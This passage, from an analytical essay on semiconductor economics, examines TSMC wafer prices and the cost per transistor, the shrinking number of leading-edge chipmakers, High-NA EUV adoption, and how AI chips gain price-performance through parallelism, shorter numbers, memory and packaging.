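TSMC has less reason to hurry, because it already sells 2 nm chips made with Low-NA machines and some of its largest customers want chips too big for a High-NA field. In September 2026 it said it would start using High-NA in volume production in 2030, which is roughly when SemiAnalysis expects High-NA to become cheaper for most layers. TSMC then plans to double the length of the masks to restore the full field, with a pilot line in 2031 and production by 2033.

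Ten High-NA machines were running at four customers by September, according to Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*. ASML expects TSMC to order them too once the technology matures, but TSMC has publicly called the machines too expensive. Raaijmakers (2026), in *TSMC waits, Intel pays for high-NA EUV*, suspects the two companies are negotiating through the media.

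ASML can influence how the costs of High-NA and Low-NA exposures compare, because it sells both kinds of machine. In July it was reportedly planning to raise the prices of Low-NA machines, which could cost TSMC billions of dollars (Shilov, 2026, *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*). If Low-NA exposures became 10% more expensive, a High-NA exposure would cost 2.3 times as much as a Low-NA one instead of 2.5 times.

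### What a billion transistors cost

A table in Stratechery calculates the cost per transistor at TSMC's nodes. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so at 28 nm, with 16.6 million transistors per square millimetre, it holds 1.17 trillion transistors. At $2,891 a wafer, a billion transistors cost $2.46. The calculation uses the whole wafer and assumes that every chip works, so the true costs are higher.

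| Node | Introduced | Million transistors per mm² | Wafer price | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 3.4 | $1,650 | $6.87 |
| 40 nm | 2008 | 9.8 | $2,274 | $3.28 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 16.6 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 20 nm | 2014 | 20.9 | $3,677 | $2.49 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 28.9 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 52.5 | $5,992 | $1.61 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
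| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |

These prices match, to the dollar, the estimates in *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Stratechery presents them as the prices at which TSMC introduced each node, but CSET modelled what wafers of every node cost in the same year, 2020. The 90 nm figure is therefore the price of a process that was already 16 years old.

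*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) also disputed the model. Jones's company sells competing cost estimates, but the objections are specific. Jones objected that CSET applied the same ratio of costs and profit to every node and used a depreciation rate that doesn't match TSMC's accounts, and concluded that the 90 nm price is too low and the 5 nm price too high. If Jones is right, transistors became cheaper faster than the table shows.

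The 20% rise at 5 nm is especially doubtful. It disappears if a 5 nm wafer cost less than about $14,200, or 17% below CSET's estimate. It also depends on the assumed gain in transistor density. CSET put the price of the same chip at $233 on 7 nm and $238 on 5 nm, a rise of only 2%. Those prices imply that 5 nm packs transistors 78% more densely, whereas Stratechery's figures give 52%.

The wafer price is the main uncertainty for newer nodes. Stratechery lists the improved version of TSMC's 3 nm process at 215.6 million transistors per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts 2 nm density about 15% higher, and TSMC's A14 should add another 20%.

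| Node | Reported wafer price | Price per billion transistors | Source of the wafer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $1.31 | Stratechery, Epoch AI |
| 3 nm | $25,000–27,000 | $1.64–1.77 | TrendForce |
| 2 nm | $22,000–24,000 | $1.26–1.37 | PhoneArena |
| 2 nm | $30,000 | $1.71 | TechNode, TrendForce |
| 1.4 nm | up to $45,000 | up to $2.14 | TechNode |

Epoch AI considers a price above $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer unlikely, but TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites suppliers who put it at $25,000 or more. If 3 nm wafers cost $20,000 and 2 nm wafers $30,000, the cost per transistor rose 30%. With the suppliers' figures, the change is between a 3% fall and a 4% rise. The 1.4 nm price forecast in TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) would mean a further 25% rise in the cost per transistor.

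After adjusting for general inflation, transistors at 2 nm are slightly cheaper than those at 7 nm were. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the $1.45 for 7 nm is about $1.80 in 2025 dollars.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper around 2011?

According to CSET's figures, the price per transistor fell by 41% from the 28 nm node of 2011 to the 7 nm node. That is about 6% a year, less than half the earlier rate of 14%. These figures don't support the view of many people in the industry that transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nm, though Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, mentions an analysis in which the cost per transistor has not fallen for more than a decade.

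People disagree partly because they count different costs. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) compares a chart of one foundry's processing costs, which kept falling, with a chart of costs to chip designers, which rose after 28 nm. The second chart probably included the fixed costs of designing the chip and making the masks, so transistors stopped getting cheaper first for companies that sell few chips.

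Even large customers saw little benefit in the 20 nm node. Nvidia and AMD skipped it for their graphics chips and stayed on 28 nm from 2011 to 2016. This fits the table, where 20 nm transistors cost slightly more than 28 nm ones.

Flamm also explains why wafers became so much more expensive. Each new node added processing steps, but the industry periodically moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each step over more chips. The last such move, from 200 to 300 mm, came around 2002 and increased wafer area 2.25-fold. Chipmakers expected to move to 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node but never did.

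Intel's own figures show no stall in 2011 in the decline of cost per transistor. Intel told investors in 2015 that its processing cost per unit of wafer area had risen 2.5-fold since 2002, while its cost per transistor had fallen by 89%. The steepest fall, 22% a year, came with the 14 nm node in 2014. Flamm found it odd that the area per transistor in Intel's figures shrank by exactly 38% at each of five earlier nodes, and suspected that Intel had drawn a trend line instead of averaging real products. Intel's next node took about five years instead of two. Even if it had saved as much per transistor as the 14 nm node did, costs would have fallen by only about 9% a year.

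Economists have approached the question through the prices of finished chips. The official US price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, by 11% a year from 2007 to 2011, and by 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that the later figures are wrong because the index follows the price of each chip model over time. Intel used to cut the price of a model as it aged, but largely stopped after the early 2000s. If Intel then launched a chip twice as fast at the same price, the index showed no change.

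Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how a chip's price depends on its quality and then compares prices at equal quality. Their preferred version fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell 6% a year.

Flamm also built a hedonic index, using many more characteristics, including clock speed, number of cores, memory and power use. It fell by only a few percent a year from 2010 to 2014. He thinks the finding of a rapid fall most likely results from variables missing from the statistical model. To show how this can happen, he simulated a market in which the price of equal-quality chips fell by $10. A model that included only speed estimated the fall at $75.

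Other evidence favours Flamm. If processors were getting so much cheaper, computer prices should have fallen quickly, but they didn't. Byrne and colleagues acknowledged this puzzle themselves (Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*). The export price of Korean DRAM memory chips fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year until 2016. By then, though, three companies made most of the world's DRAM, so weaker competition may explain part of the change. A quality-adjusted index of foundry wafer prices fell 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010, the last year it covers.

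The figures suggest that the price per transistor began falling more slowly in the early 2010s. At TSMC, it kept falling until about 2019 and has been roughly flat or rising since.

### Scarcity also raises the price

TSMC's figures above are prices, which include its profit. When demand exceeds supply, TSMC can charge more even if its production costs stay the same. TrendForce reported single-digit price increases for 2026 on the 3, 4, 5 and 7 nm nodes. For 2027, TSMC plans to raise prices by 5–10% on nodes of 7 nm and below, and possibly by a further 10–15% on orders beyond what a customer had forecast, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. Such a surcharge makes sense for a company short of capacity. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip manufacturing as a binding constraint on the expansion of AI computing.

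Scarcity also seems to play a part in wafer prices. TSMC writes off its machines over five years, and Jones estimates that the manufacturing cost of a wafer then falls by more than half. The first 5 nm machines, from 2020, were written off by 2025, yet TSMC raised the price of 5 nm wafers for 2026.

Some costs are rising. AMD reported that chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona cost 5–20% more than those from Taiwan, and TSMC expected its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by 2–3%. TSMC also asked suppliers to cut their prices by 10–20%. It is unclear how much of each price increase comes from higher costs and how much from scarcity. The difference matters for forecasts because new factories or weaker demand could reverse a scarcity premium but would not remove the extra exposures that a denser chip needs.

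### Nvidia and Intel on Moore's law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly declared Moore's law dead. As Stratechery explains his argument, buyers used to get faster, cheaper chips simply by waiting, but now wafers cost more and much of the gain in density goes into saving power. Huang proposes moving work to graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, replied in 2022 that the law was alive and well. Intel had made the same case to investors in 2015, citing its figures on falling transistor costs.

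Both had a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia makes the graphics processors that Huang recommends, and the end of cheap transistors helps justify their price. Intel needs customers and investors to believe that its expensive new processes are worthwhile.

Intel and Huang were also talking about different quantities, density and cost. Transistor density is still rising, as Intel maintained, but more slowly. At TSMC it doubled about every three years from 2004 to 2020, while at the pace from 5 nm to 2 nm, doubling takes about six years. On cost, which was the subject of Moore's original paper, the recent figures support Huang. Stratechery argued in 2023 that transistor prices were falling again with 3 nm and that early rumours about 2 nm were promising, but later reports of $30,000 wafers don't support this.

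For Nvidia's products, however, the wafer is a small part of the price. About 63 chips the size of an H100 fit on one wafer, and Epoch AI puts the price of a 4 nm wafer at about $18,500. If two-thirds of the chips work, the silicon costs about $440 per working chip, or 1.5% of the $30,000 that an H100 sold for in 2023. Doubling the wafer price would add about another $440 per working chip.

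## Why only a few firms can make the most advanced chips

A company that makes advanced chips has to recover tens of billions of dollars in fixed costs from the wafers it sells, and it bears those costs even if sales are poor. For most of the past thirty years, these costs have grown faster than chip sales. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still pay them for the most advanced processors.

### What a new node costs

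A fab for nodes below 4 nm costs $10–20 billion or more in the United States, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* (Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga, ICLE, 2025). Intel originally expected to pay about $20 billion for each of two fabs in Arizona, and TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three in Phoenix. Machines account for much of the cost. Twenty of ASML's current EUV scanners would cost about $4.7 billion, and a fab needs many other kinds of machine.

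The company also has to develop the process the fab will run. TSMC spent $6.4 billion on research and development in 2024. Intel spent $16.5 billion, though that also covered designing its own processors. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) estimated that developing a node and bringing it into production cost about as much as building a fab for it, then $7 billion.

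TSMC's 2 nm and A14 nodes are about three years apart, so a firm that built one $20 billion fab for each node and matched TSMC's research budget would spend roughly $13 billion a year. That is close to the minimum. TSMC spends far more because it builds many fabs at once. Its capital spending was $29 billion in 2024, and in July 2026 it raised its plan for that year to $60–64 billion (S&P Global, 2026).

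### From 25 makers to three

Thompson and Spanuth counted 25 companies with a leading-edge fab in 2002–03 and four in 2014–16: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries started in 2009 with the factories of the processor company AMD and took over IBM's in 2015. It planned to begin trial production of 7 nm chips in 2018 but stopped developing the process that August. AMD was already using TSMC for many of its most advanced processors.

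The other three firms still make the most advanced chips. TSMC and Samsung make 2 nm chips and Intel makes chips with its 18A process, although Samsung is still trying to raise its 2 nm yield, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*. China's largest foundry, SMIC, is nearly as big as Samsung's foundry business, but export controls restrict its access to EUV machines.

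### A ceiling on the number of makers

Let R be the yearly sales of leading-edge chips, s the share of those sales available for fixed costs, and F the yearly fixed cost of each firm. If N firms divide the sales equally, each has sR/N to spend. A firm can stay only if this covers F, so

N ≤ sR / F

Thompson and Spanuth's figures allow a rough check for 2016. Chip sales were $343 billion, and perhaps 30% came from cutting-edge chips, so cutting-edge revenue, R, was about $103 billion. According to ICLE, US chip companies have long spent around 30% of their revenue on research and capital equipment, so the share spent, s, is about 0.3. If each new node requires a $7 billion fab and $7 billion of process development, a new node every two years costs $7 billion a year. The ceiling is then 0.3 × 103 / 7, or 4.4 firms, and there were four. The match is partly luck, because with three years between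 nodes, as at Intel by then, the ceiling would be 6.6.

The formula is more useful for following the ceiling over time. Thompson and Spanuth found that the cost of a fab rose 11% a year over 25 years, while the chip market grew 5% a year from 1996 to 2016. If 25 firms were the most the market could support at the start, then fifteen years later it could support

25 × (1.05 / 1.11)¹⁵ ≈ 11

*How chips got to $1T* (Hutcheson, 2026) puts growth in integrated circuit sales slightly lower, at 4.4% a year from 1995 to 2019. The table uses the 4.4% rate in every row except the first.

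| Growth of fixed costs | Growth of sales | Firms left of 25 after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (fab only) | 5% | 10.9 |
| 11% (fab only) | 4.4% | 10.0 |
| 13% (fab and process development) | 4.4% | 7.6 |
| 19% (Rock's law) | 4.4% | 3.5 |

The number of firms making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2003 to three in 2018. Fixed costs alone would explain this drop only if they had grown 20% a year. Rock's law gives close to the right number of firms, but only because it overstates how fast fabs became more expensive.

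Part of the difference comes from assuming equal market shares. Intel dominated the market, so the other firms had much less of it to divide.

### Why firms left faster than costs rose

As a chipmaker produces more wafers, its engineers trace more defects to their causes, so yields rise and costs fall. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, cites research that found such experience curves in about sixty areas. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20%, a firm that has made eight times as many wafers as a rival, or three doublings, has costs that are 0.8³, or 51%, of the rival's. The savings can be large even within one company. Intel started selling 18A chips in 2025 and had cut the cost of the process by 40% by October 2026, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026).

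A firm that reaches a node years after TSMC is at a cost disadvantage, because it has to pay for new machines while TSMC may already have written off its own. By then, the best customers have usually chosen another foundry. They design each chip around one foundry's process, so switching means redesigning and retesting it. Apple once divided its iPhone processors between Samsung and TSMC, found it too hard to manage both, and moved everything to TSMC. Intel fell behind when it tried to make its 10 nm node without EUV, and by 2020 it had lost a lead it had held for decades. It could survive the mistake because it had income from selling its own processors, which smaller firms lacked.

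Leaving manufacturing also became easier once TSMC offered to make anyone's designs, because a chip company could then pay per wafer instead of bearing the fixed cost of a fab. AMD and IBM gave up their factories and kept designing chips. Some of the fall from 25 firms to three therefore reflects companies that found a cheaper way to stay in the chip business. Far more companies design chips now than when each needed its own fab.

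The economist John Sutton offered another explanation in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Some sunk costs, such as the price of a basic factory, are the same for every entrant, so a market that doubles in size has room for more firms. Firms choose how much to spend on others, such as research that makes their product better than a rival's. A better product earns more in a larger market, so each firm spends more on research, and the cost of keeping up rises as the market grows.

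In a simple version of this model, firms first choose how much to spend on quality and then how much to produce. If making the product 1% better raises its development cost by β%, the number of firms N satisfies

2 × (N − 1)² / N = β

The formula does not include market size, so with β at about 2.7 the market has room for three firms, however large it becomes. With β at about 16 it has room for ten, because improving quality then costs so much that outspending a rival gains little.

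Chipmakers' spending looks roughly as Sutton's theory predicts. US semiconductor companies' spending on research and capital equipment grew from $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024, but stayed near 30% of sales. TSMC's capital spending has been 30–50% of its revenue since 2009. The evidence is not decisive, because a company that sells more chips also needs more fabs to make them.

### The record of Rock's law

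Rock's law implied that a fab would cost $5 billion by the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. In a 2003 article quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, the journalist Philip Ross reported that the consultancy VLSI Research put the real cost at $2 billion, no higher than in the late 1990s. Machines processed about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s and 40 to 50 a decade later, so a fab needed fewer of them for the same output.

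Costs then rose faster again. *Slowing Moore's Law* lists fabs at about $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and one that TSMC plans for 2028 at more than $32 billion. Starting from $2 billion in 2003, the cost would have doubled four times in 25 years, or about once every six years. The comparison is rough because these fabs differ in size, but if the cost had doubled every four years, it would have reached about $150 billion by 2028.

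Rock's law, that costs double every four years, fits single machines better, and according to Ross, those were what Arthur Rock originally noticed. Moore recalled a machine that cost $12,000 in 1968. If its price had doubled every four years, it would cost about $280 million by 2026, which is between the prices of a Low-NA and a High-NA EUV scanner.

Ross thought the attention to cost was mistaken, because what matters is the value of what a fab produces. A $100 billion fab would make sense if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those from a $10 billion fab, provided someone could raise the money. This is a good answer to the fear that fabs will become too expensive to build, but it still implies that fewer firms would remain, since the owner of the $10 billion fab would go out of business.

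### Has the AI boom made room for more firms?

Integrated circuit sales grew 20.7% a year from 2019 to 2026, according to Hutcheson, and total chip sales are reaching $1 trillion this year. If fixed costs kept growing at 13% a year, the maximum number of firms the market could support rose by about 60%. Thompson and Spanuth had calculated that, if earlier trends continued, the leading edge would support only one firm by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as proof that the trends could not continue, and the trends did change, partly because sales grew faster.

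The method used for 2016 gives a ceiling of about seven firms for 2026 (30% of $1 trillion, times 0.3, divided by $13 billion). But no fourth firm has emerged, and the $1 trillion overstates what chipmakers have to spend. Hutcheson attributes the growth to higher prices rather than to many more chips, and most of the price of AI chips goes to designers and memory makers.

TSMC's sales are a better guide. It took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its 2 nm and 3 nm nodes brought in 41% of its wafer revenue, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). At that rate, the two nodes bring in about $77 billion a year. If s is 0.3, these sales could cover the minimum fixed costs of fewer than two firms. If s is 0.66, which matches TSMC's gross margin of 66%, they could cover those of almost four.

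A newcomer could not count on earning that margin. TSMC earns it partly because customers have few alternatives, and a capable fourth firm would push prices down. The newcomer would also have to catch up with a company that is still expanding, since TSMC has roughly doubled its capital spending in two years.

### TSMC's lead and Intel's return

TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue across old and new nodes in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of them in 2025.

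After GlobalFoundries left the leading edge, Paolo Gargini of the industry's roadmap group said that a company probably needs at least $30 billion in annual revenue to stay there, according to Communications of the ACM. TSMC now takes in more than that in a quarter. Samsung's foundry business takes in about $13 billion a year, so by this measure it needs the support of the rest of Samsung.

Intel Foundry had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). That includes what Intel's own product divisions pay for their chips. Counting those payments, Intel Foundry's revenue would be well ahead of Samsung's. Intel Foundry lost $1.9 billion that quarter, while TSMC spent $13.8 billion on fabs and equipment, about twice Intel Foundry's revenue.

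On 18 November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for its 18A chip process. Intel has not named the customer or disclosed the size of the order, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). Tan also said the yield was 70%, but did not explain how Intel measured it. On the same day, Microsoft agreed to use Intel's packaging technology for some of its data-centre chips, though that does not require Intel to make the silicon.

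In 2025 Intel warned that it might cancel 14A if no major customer wanted it. But by July 2026 it had promised to start volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*), although Jeong gives 2029 as the target.

Intel's return could give designers without fabs a third supplier, though it does not add a fourth leading-edge maker, since Intel was already one of the three. Gargini considered two suppliers sufficient and three great. For now, Intel is mainly useful to customers as leverage in negotiations with other suppliers, and one unnamed order is weak evidence that it can be more. But TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nm lines are fully booked, which gives customers a reason to try Intel even if they would prefer TSMC.

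Even a newcomer with plenty of money may want TSMC's help. Elon Musk is planning a large chip factory called Terafab, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the two sides were discussing how TSMC might use its capacity. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such factory, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

### Can three firms compete hard?

Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga argue that market shares are a poor measure of competition in chipmaking. Firms compete for each new node years before they can sell chips made on it, and the winner takes most of the orders. They see high profits as the reward for a risky investment that succeeded, and the winner has to spend much of those profits on the next node to keep its place. TSMC took such a risk in the early 2010s, when it borrowed $7 billion to build capacity for Apple. The two companies then depended on each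 other, because Apple had no other source for its processors and TSMC had few other buyers for so many wafers.

Intel's fall supports this view. Intel had led for decades and had plenty of money, but it lost its position through one bad decision about lithography. TSMC plans to spend about a third of its 2026 revenue on capital equipment and has around 25 construction projects under way. This also supports the view, because a monopolist that felt safe could raise its profits by building less.

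Since then, TSMC has kept the lead from 7 nm to 2 nm, which fits less well with the idea that every node reopens the contest. According to Counterpoint Research, its share of the foundry market rose from 69% in late 2024 to 73% in early 2026. Its operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter, and it is raising prices even on nodes whose first machines it has already written off. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly in its October earnings call.

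One of the paper's examples of customers switching foundries also proves little. Huawei's chip division moved from TSMC to SMIC after US export controls cut off its access to TSMC.

The paper comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research institute that accepts corporate donations and that Google has listed among the organisations it supports. Google is a TSMC customer and would gain from lower foundry prices. But like other large technology companies facing antitrust cases, it also has an interest in the broader argument that a high market share doesn't prove a lack of competition. The paper's argument also rests partly on Teece's own theory, which explains companies' success by their ability to spot and adapt to change.

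The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. The threat of losing the next node keeps TSMC investing heavily, which helps technical progress, but it has done less to hold down prices.

### One maker of EUV machines, three of advanced memory

The chipmakers' suppliers are even more concentrated. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has very few customers. The ten High-NA machines running by September 2026 are worth only about $3.8 billion in total. A second supplier would have to pay for years of research to win part of that small market. The US start-up Substrate has raised over $100 million for a different approach using X-rays from a particle accelerator. It intends to make chips itself rather than sell its machines to foundries.

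ASML's monopoly has mixed effects on competition among chipmakers. It lets ASML charge high prices, but it also means TSMC, Samsung and Intel can all buy the same scanners, and none has to develop its own. A new chipmaker would still need experience running the thousands of other steps at a high yield, which it cannot buy from ASML.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC for packaging. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years. A second foundry as good as TSMC might therefore have lowered processor prices then, but it could have done little to increase the output of finished AI chips until the memory makers expanded too. The shortage also raised memory prices for phones, cars and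 game consoles, because the same companies supply those industries.

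## Getting more computing without much smaller transistors

Transistors have stopped getting cheaper, but each generation of AI chips still does more computation per dollar. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, was about 100 times as fast as its P100 from 2016 and cost six times as much, so it did about 17 times as much computation per dollar. TSMC made the P100 at its 16 nm node and the H100 at a version of its 5 nm node, and transistor density rose less than fivefold between them. The remaining factor of about 20 in the speedup came partly from a larger chip and a faster clock, but mostly from circuits that do more useful arithmetic per transistor.

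This pair of chips makes progress look faster than it usually is. At the long-run rate of a doubling every 2.5 years, price-performance would have risen only fivefold in six years. The comparison probably measures the H100 on shorter numbers than the P100, and the H100 also has special arithmetic units that the P100 lacks.

Energy efficiency has risen about as fast as price-performance, according to Epoch AI. A dollar's worth of chips therefore draws about as much power as before, so a company that doubles its spending on chips also needs roughly twice as much new electricity.

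### More calculations at once

A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server, has to run any program reasonably well. Its designers devote much of the chip to fast memory, so that the processor rarely waits for data, and relatively little to doing many calculations at once. A graphics processor (GPU) devotes more of the chip to calculation and less to fast memory. In a comparison by Thompson and Spanuth, an Intel server CPU did 28 calculations at a time at 2.6 to 3.5 GHz, while the P100, a GPU, did 3,584 at 1.1 GHz. The P100 could therefore do 40 to 54 times as many calculations per second.

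Nvidia's own tests found a gain of more than 35-fold on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won a major contest in 2012. Some programs for plasma physics and oil exploration ran only five times as fast. Amdahl's law explains why gains vary so much. If a share p of the running time can be split up and made s times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

With p at 95% and s at 40, the program runs about 14 times as fast. Even with unlimited parallel units, it could never run more than 20 times as fast.

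The work of running AI models splits so easily across parallel units that designers usually reach other limits before they run out of work to split. Each added unit needs transistors and power. Shrinking transistors used to supply both, by fitting more of them on a chip and reducing the energy each operation used. Once density and energy per operation stop improving, adding parallel units requires a larger chip and more electricity.

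### Shorter numbers

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits makes the value less precise, but the circuits that multiply it get smaller and the chip has less data to move. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip about eight times as fast. Price-performance usually doubles every two and a half years, so an eightfold gain would normally take seven and a half years.

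Designers gained even more by combining shorter numbers with tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, operations per second rose only about 20% a year without such changes, a rate that triples speed in six years.

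A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. Even if models somehow worked with single bits, chips would gain only another factor of four.

### Faster memory

Arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait because thousands of short connections join it to the processor. The P100 could read 732 gigabytes a second from its HBM, while the Intel CPU could read 77 gigabytes a second from its ordinary memory.

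Memory has still fallen behind. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every four. Over a decade, those rates make arithmetic about 20 times faster but increase memory capacity and bandwidth less than sixfold.

*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, shows how much this reduces the value of smaller transistors. It extends Amdahl's law by dividing a program's running time into steps limited by memory bandwidth (b), by arithmetic (c) and by delays (d). If these steps become s_b, s_c and s_d times faster, then

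speed-up = 1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + d/s_d)

For a typical language model, the article uses 26% for bandwidth, 64% for arithmetic and 10% for delays. Moving from a 12 nm to a 3 nm node makes the arithmetic up to 14.5 times faster and, in a middle case, shortens the delays 2.6-fold. It does nothing for memory bandwidth, which designers can improve at any node. The result is

1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

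A traditional reading of Moore's law would predict an eightfold gain. If anything, the model slightly overestimates gains. In the article's comparison of one Nvidia chip with its predecessor on six AI tasks, the model predicted gains of 1.8-fold to 2.4-fold, and the measured gains were 1.2-fold to 2.2-fold.

The same formula shows that improving memory and transistors together helps more than improving each separately. Doubling the bandwidth of the 12 nm chip makes the model run only 15% faster. Moving to 3 nm alone gives a 2.9-fold gain, and doubling the bandwidth as well raises that to 4.7-fold.

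Designers can't add high-bandwidth memory (HBM) indefinitely. Its connections run along the processor's edge, and a processor with four times the area has only twice the edge length. HBM is also expensive and in short supply.

### Several chips in one package

The H100's processor nearly fills the largest area that a scanner can print at once. For the B200, Nvidia therefore put two processors of about 800 square millimetres each in one package and joined them with small silicon bridges. Data moves across a bridge faster and with less energy than it would between separate packages.

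Putting two processors in one package doubles the silicon in a chip, but also roughly doubles its cost and power use. Larger packages therefore increase the computation per chip much more than the computation per dollar, although they help with models that spend a lot of time moving data between chips.

Larger packages also fail more often. If each part has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, a package with 10 parts works 82% of the time and one with 20 parts 67% of the time. When a package fails, the manufacturer also loses the working processors and memory in it. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of B200 packages work. Stacking processors would shorten the connections further, but would make the heat harder to remove.

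### What an AI chip costs to make

Epoch AI also estimated how much of an AI chip's cost comes from leading-edge silicon. For every AI chip designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, it estimated the cost of the memory, the processor silicon (the "logic"), the packaging and the remaining parts. It then multiplied these costs by the number of chips made each quarter to get total spending on each component.

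| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Range for late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 60–67% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | 10–16% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 8–10% |

The ranges show the effect of setting one component's cost to its lowest or highest plausible value while the other costs stay at their central estimates. If the other costs are off in the opposite direction, logic's share could be anywhere from 9% to 19%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

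Logic makes up 13% of the total cost of components, so a 50% rise in its cost would raise the total by 6.5%. The same rise in the cost of memory would add more than 31%. The higher reports imply that 2 nm wafers cost about 50% more than 3 nm wafers, but even an increase that large matters less than a moderate rise in memory prices.

These figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* cover only the chip, not networking, cooling, buildings or the other parts of a data centre. Leading-edge silicon is therefore an even smaller share of the cost of a complete AI computer.

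### How little of the price is silicon

The processors' share is smaller still when the designer's profit is included. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900, packaging for $1,100 and the two processors for $900. Failed packages add about $1,000, and the remaining parts cost roughly $500. Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000, so the processors make up 2–3% of the price, or 3–4% if part of the cost of failed packages is counted with them.

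If the processors became 50% more expensive and Nvidia passed on only the extra dollars, the price would rise by less than 2%. If Nvidia instead kept its percentage margin, the price would rise in proportion to the cost, by about 9%. Nvidia's recent behaviour is somewhere in between. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. In August, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had lowered expectations for the following year to 72–73% because the company was absorbing some cost increases (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*).

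High margins also leave room for prices to fall. If Nvidia's gross margin dropped from 75% to 50%, it would sell the same chip for half as much. That would be worth about two and a half years of progress at the usual rate, with no technical improvement. But a cut that large could happen only once, and Nvidia has little reason to lower prices while demand exceeds supply.

Higher wafer prices alone are therefore unlikely to make AI computing unaffordable. Slower scaling does more harm by making each new chip a smaller improvement on the last.

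### Fast lanes and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth argued that better CPUs used to attract more buyers, and the extra sales paid for research and factories that made the next CPUs better still. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new factories in about a decade. Nearly everyone benefited because they used the same kind of processor.

They compared this with the history of the electric motor. Around 1917 an American company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that households could attach to sewing machines and other appliances. The motor never improved fast enough to suit every use, so manufacturers eventually built a different motor into each appliance. CPUs stayed general-purpose because they improved so quickly that a specialized chip soon lost its advantage.

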